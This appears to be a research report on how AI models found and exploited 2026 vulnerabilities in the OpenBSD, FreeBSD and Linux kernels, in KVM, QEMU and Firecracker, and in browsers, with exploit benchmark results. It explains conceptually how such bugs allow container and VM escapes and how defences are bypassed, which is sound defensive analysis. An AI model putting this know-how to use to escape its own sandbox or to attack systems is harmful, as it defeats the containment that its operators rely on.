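The bug is in the code for TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends so the receiver can acknowledge what arrived. Under the original rules, the receiver could acknowledge only the data before the first gap. If the third of ten packets went missing, the sender had to resend the third and everything after it. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, which lets the receiver also report the later packets it has.

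To use these reports, the sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of data that the receiver still lacks. The kernel deletes a hole when an acknowledgement covers it, and adds one to the end of the list when an acknowledgement reveals a new gap beyond the earlier ones.

Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes in this code. First, the kernel checked that an acknowledged range ended within the data it had recently sent, but not that the range started there. The missing check is normally harmless, because acknowledging older data again changes nothing. Second, if a single acknowledgement deleted the last remaining hole and also added a new one, the kernel tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, wrote to an invalid address and crashed.

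This combination looks impossible because no ordinary number meets both conditions on where the range starts. The range has to start at or before the beginning of the hole to delete it, and after the highest data acknowledged so far, which is further along, to add a new one.

TCP's sequence numbers, however, go back to zero after about 4.3 billion. The kernel compares them like times on a clock face, taking the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 12 o'clock and the highest acknowledged data is at 1 o'clock. Half past six is five and a half hours both before 12 and after 1, so the kernel places it both before the hole and after the acknowledged data. The method works for real data, which never extends halfway round the clock. But because of the missing check, an attacker could pick a starting number on the far side of the clock and meet both conditions at once.

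A fuzzer can easily generate acknowledgements, but few would have this effect. If the two points on the clock are 10,000 bytes apart, only about one starting number in 430,000 meets both conditions. The right numbers also depend on the connection, so a fixed list of extreme values wouldn't help much. Code coverage wouldn't help much either, because normal traffic already runs both the code that deletes holes and the code that adds them. A person or model reading the code can work out whether any number satisfies both conditions.

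The bug let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it repeatedly, but not take control of it or read anyone's data. It was still the most serious flaw found in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total.

### Control from the network

Mythos Preview found a bug in the network file-sharing server built into the kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system. The bug let an attacker anywhere on the internet take full control of the server without logging in. While checking a user's identity, the server copied part of the request into a buffer with room for 96 bytes, after checking only that the data was no longer than 400 bytes. The model found the bug and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first prompt.

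This mistake is far simpler than the one in OpenBSD, yet it lasted 17 years. Carlini and colleagues suggest that models do well on such bugs because they can search every important file, including those that people skip, assuming someone has already checked them.

Linux has held up better against attacks from the network. Carlini told a security conference in 2026 that he had used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable buffer overflows in the Linux kernel, one of them 23 years old, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. But in April, Carlini and colleagues reported that despite several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable memory errors it found in Linux, which they attribute to the kernel's layered defences. These may not be the same bugs, but "remotely exploitable" probably means that such a bug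 could allow a remote attack, not that anyone had carried one out. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Mythos Preview did build several exploits that gave root access.

### Mainframe code on ordinary machines

Code can also become exposed to attackers years after it was written. XBOW, which sells an automated hacking system, found the flaw CVE-2026-72018 in Linux code of this kind. The code implements SMC-D, which lets virtual machines on an IBM mainframe exchange data through shared memory. SMC-D couldn't run on a typical x86 computer, so few people had examined its code closely.

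Recent versions of Linux rebuilt SMC-D on a more general layer, which includes a virtual device that lets a machine connect to itself. As a result, any ordinary x86 machine can now run the feature. XBOW's system did most of the work of choosing the code, finding the flaw and confirming it. The flaw let an attacker make a 16-byte write, which looked too weak to matter to a human reviewer but was enough to gain root access. Kernel developers patched the flaw in July 2026.

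The attack requires administrative rights over the whole machine's network, which ordinary users don't have, although Cybernews describes the attacker as an unprivileged user. The flaw is therefore much less useful to an attacker than those in OpenAI's count, and OpenAI's scouts might have passed over it for that reason. The case still shows that a list of reachable code goes out of date, because a new feature can unintentionally make old code reachable. An earlier search that skipped that code doesn't show that it is safe.

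### Which of the named Linux flaws did AI find?

Several Linux flaws disclosed in 2026 became known by name, and press reports often credit AI with finding them. The best-supported case is Copy Fail, a logic bug in the kernel's cryptography code that dates from 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, said he used the company's Xint Code tool to find it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Lee reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, five weeks before Theori made it public. Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company, says the search took a single prompt, though one prompt can contain a lot of human knowledge, such as which part of the kernel deserves attention.

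The evidence that AI found Fragnesia, another flaw that gives ordinary users root access, is poor. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) credits the discovery to AI tools "including Claude Mythos and OpenAI Daybreak". But that page is an AI-generated summary of a news article and doesn't name anyone who used either tool. It is also odd for two competing companies' products to share one discovery. Cybernews lists Dirty Frag with Copy Fail and Fragnesia but doesn't credit any tool with finding it. On this evidence, only Copy Fail should count as an AI discovery among the three.

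The finders of two other flaws do credit AI. Nebula Security says its VEGA tool found GhostLock, a flaw that let the kernel keep using a pointer to memory it had already released. The bug had been in Linux for about 15 years, according to Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*. Linux Pro Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* (2026) reports that the security company Qualys found RefluXFS, a race condition in the XFS file system, during a research project with Claude Mythos Preview. Theori, Nebula and XBOW were each describing their own tool, so they had a commercial reason to play down the human contribution, whereas Qualys was using another company's model.

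Jaeyoung Chung discovered Bad Epoll, a flaw that gives any local user root access on Linux desktops, servers and Android devices. According to Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll*, Anthropic's Mythos had already reviewed that section of code and found a related flaw, but missed this one. So a model's review is weak evidence that the code is now safe, even when the review finds a real bug.

Different searchers also find the same bugs. The researcher Jia Jie, working with AI help, prepared an exploit for a flaw in the kernel's network scheduler to enter in the TyphoonPwn contest. The flaw had been in the kernel for two or three years, but KyleBot, an AI system, independently reported it two days before the contest began. Likewise, 403 flaws in OpenAI's set were already fixed or under discussion. This overlap might mean that the supply of findable bugs is limited, or only that similar models notice similar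 mistakes. Bad Epoll shows that other bugs can remain.

The number of kernel flaws that developers fix has risen sharply. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a graph showing that a Linux release used to fix about 500 CVEs, and TechSpot (2026) puts the recent figure at nearly 2,000. TechSpot attributes the rise to AI, which is plausible given the discoveries above, but the total also includes flaws that people found without it.

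### What the findings mean for containers

A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user root access may also let a program escape a container. Probably far fewer than OpenAI's 948 flaws would work from inside a well-configured container, because the agents attacked from an ordinary account on a desktop system, and a container's system-call filter can block access to the code that a particular exploit needs. At least a few would probably work, since the same pipeline also produced 21 root exploits for a hardened kernel that exposes less code.

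How much a filter helps depends on where the flaw is. Copy Fail let an unprivileged program change the host's page cache, the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. Containers on the same host can share those copies, so the flaw could let an attacker escape from a container. But the attacker had to use an interface to the kernel's cryptography code that most programs never use. Bugcrowd advised operators who couldn't patch quickly to block that interface.

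GhostLock is harder to filter out because it is in the kernel's futex code, which lets threads wait for one another, and blocking futexes altogether would break many programs. Linux Journal reports that the exploit worked 97% of the time, took about five seconds and could also escape from containers.

Malware in a container could have exploited the flaw XBOW found only if the container had network-administration rights, which operators give some containers so that those containers can manage the host's network. The malware could then have taken over the host and every other container on it.

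OpenAI's researchers advise treating a low-privileged account on a machine without the latest patches as equivalent to root access, at least when the attacker is well resourced. It would be sensible to treat a container on an unpatched host much the same way, unless its filter is known to block the vulnerable code. But operators can't patch flaws they haven't heard of, which in October included several hundred found by OpenAI.

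OpenAI therefore also recommends stronger isolation, such as Firecracker or gVisor. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel directly. Bugcrowd also recommends gVisor or small virtual machines for hosts that run containers from different customers or code written by AI agents. An exploit for one of the 948 flaws, if run inside a Firecracker virtual machine, would normally give the attacker control of only that virtual machine's kernel.

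## What has AI found in hypervisors?

AI has far fewer published discoveries in hypervisors than in kernels and browsers. The best-documented discovery, PwnEscape, was in the Linux networking code that a host runs for its guests, not in a hypervisor. People using language models have also found bugs in Firecracker, QEMU and VirtualBox. Three other serious escapes of 2026 were in KVM itself, but it is unclear whether AI helped find them.

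### Where a guest can reach the host

A guest can attack the host only through code that the host runs for it. Some of that code is in KVM, which imitates parts of a processor, including its memory management and its handling of interrupts, the signals devices send when they require a response. KVM runs inside the host kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it may gain control of that kernel immediately.

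The virtual machine monitor's emulated devices are another target. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* lists earlier QEMU flaws in a virtual floppy-disk controller, a USB controller and a network card. OtterSec's *From virtio-snd 0-Day to Hypervisor Escape* (2026) describes an escape through QEMU's virtual sound device. The bug overflowed a buffer with bytes the attacker couldn't choose. OtterSec turned it into a reliable escape, although researchers often dismiss such bugs as only causing crashes. It is unclear whether AI helped.

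An attacker can use network traffic to get past the monitor, because in many KVM setups the guest's packets go through the host kernel's ordinary networking code. Guests under different monitors use the same code, so a small, carefully written monitor doesn't protect against a bug in it.

### How PwnEscape worked

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was a bug in how the host kernel finished checksums, the numbers that let the receiver of a packet detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum blank and attach instructions that specify which bytes to add up and where to write the result. The host kernel carries out these instructions later.

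The kernel didn't check these instructions well enough. A guest could make it write the checksum over part of the packet's header after it had already checked the header. According to the finders' report, which Cybernews quotes, this raised the recorded header length from 20 bytes to 60. The whole packet was only 28 bytes long, so when the kernel copied 60 bytes, the last 32 came from neighbouring host memory. The outgoing packet carried them to the attacker.

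The finders say this exposes "an entirely new class of attacks in Linux networking". The underlying mistake is an old one, in which a program checks a value and keeps relying on the check after the value has changed. But other networking code may depend on the same instructions from the guest. The fix adds a check in five places, according to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, regards it as an additional safeguard, with a more thorough check of the incoming instructions still to come.

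Gerke also reports that kernel developers traced the mistake to Linux 2.6.27, from 2008. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, listed only versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, perhaps because it supports only those. Developers also patched the newer 7.2 series, so the longer range is probably right, which would make the flaw about 18 years old.

The Linux kernel's CVE team rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. Cloud customers usually have full control of their own guests, so this requirement wouldn't stop a malicious customer. It could slow a program confined to a container inside the guest, as in Vercel's design, because the program might have to take over the guest's kernel first.

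### What the finders showed in production and in the lab

The first reports made the attack on Vercel sound like a complete takeover. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, the bounty notification described an escape from the virtual machine to its host, which would let an attacker read and change other customers' data and run code. Paulos Yibelo, who found the flaw, said it gave root access on the host.

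Clubic's later article, *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production systems, but that the full takeover happened on the researchers' lab machines. Gerke puts the production leak at about 32 bytes per packet. An attacker could repeat the leak, and the stolen bytes might include secrets or addresses useful in a further attack. The production leak was a serious breach of the isolation boundary but not an escape, because none of the attacker's code ran on the host.

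In the lab, the finders used the flaw to change selected 64-byte pieces of the host kernel's memory. They later used it to make Firecracker run a function of their choice with root privileges on the host. The function only printed proof that it had run, and the guest kept working afterwards. Clubic reports that the team's tests also crashed a server and its virtual machines. No one has publicly confirmed a malicious attack that used the flaw.

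iTnews points out that, for the Firecracker demonstration, Yibelo ran the monitor as root and without the jailer that should confine it. In a production system set up as Amazon recommends, the same attack on the Firecracker process would have given the attacker much less access. The jailer may not fully contain such an attack, though, because the host kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions and the finders had already shown that they could change kernel memory. They haven't publicly demonstrated an escape from a jailed Firecracker.

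AWS said in a bulletin on 15 October that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda or Fargate services. This is compatible with the leak at Vercel, whose sandbox runs on servers rented from EC2. Vercel rents whole physical machines and runs KVM and Firecracker on them itself, so the vulnerable host kernel was probably one that Vercel managed. Lambda and Fargate also use Firecracker, so using it does not by itself determine whether a service is exposed.

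### What the model contributed to PwnEscape

Yibelo's team at the company pwn.ai used GPT-5.6 Sol in an experimental scaffold called Omega-Pwn. Clubic reports that they found the flaw in three days and spent under $700 on the model. The researchers directed the investigation, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results. The $700 figure comes from the company that built the scaffold and excludes the researchers' time. Even so, three days is very little time to find a flaw that had been in Linux since 2008.

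Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, later reported rediscovering the bug faster, in under two hours, after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's bounty. Ka's AI assistant needed only the hint "VirtIO", the name of a standard interface between guests and virtual devices. Yibelo replied that the search had become much easier once developers began discussing the bug on public mailing lists.

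Ka knew that a serious bug existed and roughly where to look, so the two hours can't be compared directly with Yibelo's three days. The rediscovery is better evidence that a vague announcement does little to hide a bug. Vercel had named KVM and confirmed an escape before anyone published technical details, and that may have been most of the information a researcher with a capable model needed.

### A memory error in a memory-safe monitor

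In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory-safety bug in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. They did not name the monitor because the bug had no patch yet. The bug let a malicious guest write outside a buffer in the monitor's memory on the host. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could easily cause a crash this way and might conceivably use the bug as part of a longer exploit chain. The model tried to build a working exploit but failed.

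Memory-safe languages don't rule out such bugs because they let programmers bypass the usual checks. In Rust, for example, a programmer can mark a section of code as unsafe and handle memory addresses directly. A monitor written in Rust needs some unsafe code because it has to work with raw memory to communicate with the hardware.

The unnamed monitor was probably Firecracker. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of bugs found by Claude models listed 95 CVEs as of 2 November. One was CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker flaw that Amazon patched in April, and no other virtual machine monitor was on the list. Firecracker is written in Rust, the flaw's consequences match those that Carlini and colleagues reported, and Amazon published its bulletin on the same day as their report. But the report still didn't name the monitor in July, three months after Amazon's fix, so the match remains an inference.

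The Firecracker bug concerned a queue, a shared list through which a guest passes requests to a virtual device. The guest could change the queue's size after the device had started, and Firecracker could then write outside its buffer. Here too, the host's code apparently relied on a value that the guest could change later. A fuzzer would have to start the device correctly and then change the size, whereas someone reading the code could check directly whether the size can still change.

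The danger was limited because the bug was in a way of connecting virtual devices that an operator had to switch on. AWS said that running code on the host would also require other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular settings for saved virtual machines. An attacker could use a custom kernel on a service that lets customers supply their own. AWS said that none of its own services were affected.

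Edera argues from this bug that AI can thoroughly audit Firecracker's roughly 50,000 lines within hours, and that models will find bugs in any virtual machine monitor faster than developers can fix them. Edera sells a competing product, based on Xen, that doesn't use such a monitor. But one bug doesn't show that a model examined the rest of the code thoroughly or that many more bugs remain.

### QEMU and VirtualBox

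Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape from QEMU and from UTM, an app that runs QEMU on Apple devices. It is part of a series on AI-discovered bugs, for which Calif pairs frontier models with human experts. The flaw let a guest write to QEMU's memory on the host, but the attacker also had to read memory to know where to write. Calif says Claude found a way to read that memory by itself from a single prompt, using QEMU's built-in server for viewing a guest's screen remotely. None of the published QEMU escapes that Calif reviewed had leaked memory that way.

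Claude had instructions to look for a way to turn the write into a read without modifying QEMU, using only what a guest can do. It therefore solved a well-defined problem about a bug it already had. This is useful evidence that a model can help with a difficult part of an escape, but weaker evidence that it can find the bug.

The attack on UTM also requires an unusual setup. According to Calif, the attacker must already have root access in a guest that runs in emulation mode with the remote-viewing server turned on. In emulation mode, software imitates the whole processor, while cloud companies normally let guests run directly on the real one. On a Mac, the attacker would need another bug to escape Apple's App Sandbox.

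The name QEMUtiny, also from 2026, refers to a QEMU escape. It is unclear whether this is Calif's bug or a separate one, so it is not counted here as another AI discovery.

Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* describes CVE-2025-53024, a bug that language models found in VirtualBox's emulated graphics card. General-purpose models had lacked the necessary context, so Cyera fine-tuned existing models and had them trace how data moved through the code. The researchers wrote a proof of concept that crashed the hypervisor but did not run code on the host.

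Cyera calls the discovery independent, which suggests that someone else had also found the flaw. Rediscovering a real bug is a reasonable test of a method, but it doesn't support Cyera's claim that the method can find expert-level vulnerabilities "systematically and at scale". Supporting that claim would take results from many bugs or several hypervisors.

### Three escapes from KVM

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported three KVM escapes in 2026, known as ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape. All three used bugs in KVM's code inside the host kernel, so an attacker didn't have to break out of a virtual machine monitor first.

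Januscape and Zapscape were both in code that manages a guest's memory. A guest keeps a map from the addresses its programs use to what it treats as physical memory, and the host keeps a second map from there to real physical memory. Modern processors can do both translations in hardware. On older ones, the hypervisor had to combine the two maps into one, called a shadow page table, and KVM still contains the code for this.

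Most ordinary guests no longer use that code. But nested virtualization adds another layer of translation, for which KVM goes back to shadow page tables, as SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains. An attacker who can run a hypervisor inside a guest can therefore reach old code that few people use or review. The NecoFuzz experiments showed that fuzzers haven't tested nested virtualization well either.

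Januscape is a flaw in KVM that dates from 2010. KVM could keep using part of its memory-management data after releasing it, which let a guest take over the host. Linux Pro Magazine calls it the first guest-to-host exploit that works on both Intel and AMD processors. Kim used it in kvmCTF, a Google programme that gives researchers a KVM system to attack in a lab. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). By comparison, Vercel paid $50,000 for PwnEscape, the maximum in its contest.

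Zapscape was a similar error in the code that runs when KVM reclaims shadow pages. According to Kim's *Zapscape*, it let a guest run commands on the host as root. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* adds that even crashing the host would do serious harm, because a customer renting one virtual machine could bring down all the others on the same computer.

ITScape was a race condition in the part of KVM that emulates the interrupt controller on Arm processors, which KVM supports with partly separate code. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) calls it the first publicly documented guest-to-host escape on KVM for 64-bit Arm.

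There is no good evidence about whether Kim used AI to find any of the three. SC Media quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who contrasts the one researcher motivated by Google's bounty with AI tools that could search every neglected part of the kernel at once. Krell seems to assume that Kim found Januscape without AI, but he is an outsider and isn't reporting Kim's own account. The three flaws show that KVM had serious bugs to find in 2026, but not whether current models would have found them.

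### How the record compares with kernels and browsers

Only about four AI discoveries in hypervisors have enough public detail to assess. That count includes Cyera's rediscovery and assumes that the virtual machine monitor Anthropic left unnamed is Firecracker. Only PwnEscape gave its finders root access on a host, and that was in the lab. No discovery clearly credited to AI was in KVM's own code. By comparison, OpenAI's agents built root exploits for 948 separate Linux flaws in one run, and Anthropic's models found 13 sandbox escapes in Chrome.

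Security Arsenal's *AI Agents Are Breaking Out of QEMU/KVM VMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine three times in a Trail of Bits test, at least partly by using bugs that were already public.

Four cases are too few to estimate how many bugs remain or how often a model would find one. They are also a biased sample, since companies tend to publish their successes but not the searches that found nothing. The results of the Linux run include how much code the agents read and how many suspected bugs they failed to reproduce. There are no comparable figures for a hypervisor.

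AI may have found few hypervisor bugs partly because of stronger isolation, though that explains less in the case of QEMU, which has a large body of device code. Hypervisors are also awkward to test because an agent needs a host it can crash and restart, and for bugs like Januscape it also needs nested virtualization.

Some discoveries may be unpublished. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629. It names a project only after the disclosure period ends, so the reports on unnamed projects could include more hypervisor bugs. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't cover closed-source products such as VMware's hypervisors or Microsoft's Hyper-V. *AI Code Sandboxes* compares five products for isolating AI-written code on several measures, including the number of published vulnerabilities, and warns against relying on any single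 one.

It is also possible that few people have looked hard. The PwnEscape flaw had been in Linux for about 18 years when Vercel opened its contest in August 2026, and kernel developers accepted a fix less than two months later.

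## How often does a discovered bug become a working escape?

Most vulnerabilities never become escapes, even when a capable model works on them. In a 2026 test of 898 known bugs, the best model exploited 17% with standard defences switched off and 5% with them on. The share is much higher for bugs that experts have already confirmed to be exploitable.

### What stands between a bug and an escape

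A memory-safety bug usually lets an attacker do one small thing, such as read a few bytes past a buffer or overwrite a single value. To run their own code, attackers normally need much more control over what they read and write, and operating systems and browsers have several defences that keep them from gaining it.

Address randomisation hides where code and data are in memory, so many attacks need a bug that leaks an address. In a kernel, this defence is called KASLR.

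Most systems also prevent memory from being writable and executable at the same time, a rule known as W^X. An attacker can't write new code into a buffer and run it, so they have to make the program run pieces of its existing code in a harmful order. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places near a function's return address, which is where the program continues after the function ends. A typical overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops.

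These protections can have gaps. The FreeBSD bug that let Claude Mythos Preview take over a server from the internet was a simple overflow that canaries should stop. But Carlini and colleagues explain that FreeBSD's compiler settings add canaries only to functions that contain character arrays, and this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the address where its kernel loads. Without a working exploit, a reviewer who knew only that the kernel used canaries might have dismissed the bug as harmless.

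Browsers add defences of their own. Esage (2026), who spent several weeks finding and exploiting Chrome bugs, had to deal with three Chrome-specific ones, including the V8 heap sandbox. An attacker must also escape the restricted process. According to Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a full attack on an application that bundles Chromium and keeps its sandbox on requires three bugs: one to corrupt memory in V8, one to leave the heap sandbox and one to escape the process.

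Hacktron chose the chat application Discord because its main window had no process sandbox, so an exploit needed only two bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the exploit, but the work took a week and $2,283, and a researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends.

### 181 exploits in a JavaScript shell

In early 2026 Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found. The model had to read and write a local file on the target. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them.

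Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which wrote a working exploit in 181 attempts. In another 29, it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a late stage of an exploit. Many of the 181 exploits probably use the same bugs, because Opus 4.6 made hundreds of attempts on only dozens of bugs, according to Anthropic. The exact number of attempts is unpublished, so the success rate is uncertain, but the improvement over the earlier two successes is too large to be luck.

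All these exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, a small program that runs a browser's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Anthropic's shell imitated a Firefox content process but lacked the process sandbox and some other defences. So none of the 181 exploits was an escape. Any that also worked in a full browser would still have left the attacker inside a restricted process.

Moving an exploit out of V8's shell can also be difficult, because the shell offers test functions that no web page can call. Calif had an exploit chain that relied on one of these functions and asked Claude to adapt it to Chrome. Claude tried many strategies but found a realistic replacement for the function only after a researcher gave it a hint.

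### Linux from inside and from the network

Mythos Preview had more success against complete systems when it started from an ordinary user's account on Linux. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four vulnerabilities into an exploit that gave root access.

The same researchers gave the model a list of 100 publicly known memory-corruption bugs in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working root exploits for more than half of them, or more than a fifth of the full list. One exploit used the ipset bug that syzbot had reported as a harmless-looking read. Another needed several bugs, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

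The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail need network-administration rights, which ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines. In a few cases, the model also referred to published exploit walkthroughs. The researchers doubt that memorization explains the results, because the model has written equally complex exploits for new bugs.

Mythos Preview had not exploited any Linux vulnerability remotely by April 2026, despite several thousand scans. By October, an unreleased Claude model had written an exploit that gives a remote attacker root access without a password, according to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*. The exploit works on servers that accept connections over Multipath TCP, a TCP extension that lets one connection use several network paths.

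The bug was a race condition. When the attacker lost the race, the connection failed but the server kept running, so the attacker could try again as often as necessary. The demonstration took 48 minutes to leak an address and defeat KASLR, and another five minutes to run a command. Kernel developers have fixed the flaw in every maintained version, although Mynavi News reported that Linux distributions differed in how far they had applied the fix.

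It is unclear whether Mythos Preview could have exploited this bug if it had found it. Either way, the April result covered only the bugs one model found, so it was not good evidence that Linux's defences would stop every remote attack.

### Through both browser sandboxes

Mythos Preview also contributed to an exploit that chained four browser vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues describe a web page, apparently from the same case, that could write directly to the kernel when someone visited it.

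The model found the first bugs and built the early part of the exploit by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to add a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation. The finished exploit is therefore better evidence of what experts can do with the model than of what the model can do alone. Anthropic had not named the browser because the flaws were unpatched.

The Chrome exploit chain that Anthropic published in October, after Google had fixed the four flaws it used, is easier to assess. Anthropic did not describe a complete chain for the other Chrome sandbox escapes it had reported, but some may be just as usable, since researchers have little reason to build a demonstration for each.

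### ExploitGym: the same bugs with defences off and on

Single successes are weak evidence of how often a bug becomes an exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit. Each target held a secret that the agent could read only by running code with rights it should not have. A second agent checked that the exploit used the assigned bug.

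The kernel tasks test a real isolation boundary, because the agent starts in a restricted process and has to take over the kernel to reach the secret. The V8 tasks use the engine's shell, so they involve no process sandbox.

Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the main defences off. They then repeated the successful ones with address randomisation and, depending on the target, stack canaries, the V8 heap sandbox or limits on which kernel code the agent could reach.

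| Target | Bugs | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4 went from solving 54 tasks to 3, and the other four models went from between 4 and 15 each to zero. In the kernel, even GPT-5.5 exploited only 4% of the bugs with defences on. Kernel bugs are hard to exploit because other programs constantly rearrange the kernel's memory, many of the bugs depend on timing, and a failed attempt often crashes the machine and leaves few clues about what went wrong.

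These rates probably understate what the models could do, because each model had only one attempt per bug. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours with the defences off, it was still producing new exploits at the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Some of the 898 bugs may be impossible to exploit. But the agents started with a known bug and an input that triggered it, and a real attacker would first have to find both.

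The success counts also leave out exploits that used a bug other than the one assigned. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but used a different bug in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210. OpenAI's agents also used a different bug in an early run on Linux. The totals that include these exploits are a better measure of the danger from attackers.

Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests, and Claude alone judged whether each exploit had used the right bug. In a comparison with human reviewers, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of 58 exploits, so its errors are unlikely to have changed the score much. All the scores date from May 2026, and models released since then would probably do better.

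### The 73% figure for V8

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 V8 bugs that Google had already patched. The models could see the patches and attacked standard versions of the engine with its defences on. Each model had 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

The benchmark scores 16 milestones, from running the faulty line to executing any code the attacker wants. Automatic tests check each one, and a model can't pass them by claiming success or memorising an answer. The test for reading memory at will, for example, requires the exploit to return a random number that the test has just hidden at a new address.

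Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs, or 44%. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did on one bug when run in OpenAI's coding tool. With occasional hints, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder.

The 73% figure comes from a conference talk, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026), which reported that Mythos achieved code execution on 30 of the 41 bugs (73%) and GPT-5.5 on 68%, while Gemini and Kimi achieved it on none. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 could trigger 39 of the bugs.

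Brumley didn't explain why these scores were so much higher. More attempts might account for Mythos's increase from 18 or 21 to 30, but they seem less likely to explain GPT-5.5's increase from two bugs to about 28. ExploitGym also found a wide gap between the two models on V8, 17 exploits to 3 with the defences on. The paper's 44% is the safer figure because its test conditions are public.

Code execution in this test requires escaping V8's heap sandbox, so the successful exploits did that. The benchmark runs V8 in its shell, so the models had no chance to escape Chrome's process sandbox, and the result doesn't show whether they could have. People sometimes repeat the 73% figure with the claim that the models never escaped the sandbox, but that claim confuses the two sandboxes, and Brumley doesn't make it in the talk.

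With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench and 9% of those in ExploitGym. The choice of bugs probably explains much of the difference. Lee had checked by hand that all 41 bugs in ExploitBench were exploitable, while ExploitGym includes crashes found by a fuzzer that may not be exploitable. ExploitGym also did not provide the patch. A maintainer with unsorted crash reports should expect a rate closer to 9%.

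A later test suggests that public models have caught up with part of this. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, in its most powerful setting, studied V8's recent security fixes and built a complete renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome. The model took three days and needed few hints, whereas Opus 4.6 had needed 20 hours of help three months earlier. A weaker setting of the same model and xAI's Grok 4.5 both got stuck after leaking addresses. The task ended with code execution and did not include escaping the process sandbox.

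### A hardened kernel

Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers who can exploit a hardened Linux system. In October 2026 OpenAI ran its agents on an adapted version of that system and obtained 21 privilege escalations for about $32,936, or roughly $1,570 each. Its earlier run on an ordinary desktop system found 948 usable flaws at about $1,280 each.

If the two costs cover similar work, hardening made each success only about a fifth more expensive, but there were far fewer successes. This suggests hardening helps mainly by putting buggy code out of an attacker's reach, and does less to protect the code that remains reachable. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have differed in how much code the agents examined and how long they tried. The system was also OpenAI's adaptation, so the 21 successes were not wins in Google's programme.

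Neither benchmark includes a hypervisor, so there is no success rate to set beside PwnEscape's lab attack on Firecracker.

### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. Tedious defences work because people run out of time or patience. Those limits don't apply to a model, so the researchers expect such defences to become much weaker. They expect hard barriers, such as KASLR and W^X, to remain useful.

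The results fit the first half of this prediction well. Expert testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. In Brumley's benchmark, the model exploited one V8 bug by a route that experts had considered too difficult in practice. It also exploited another V8 bug on ordinary x86 processors, which the team's expert had doubted anyone could do.

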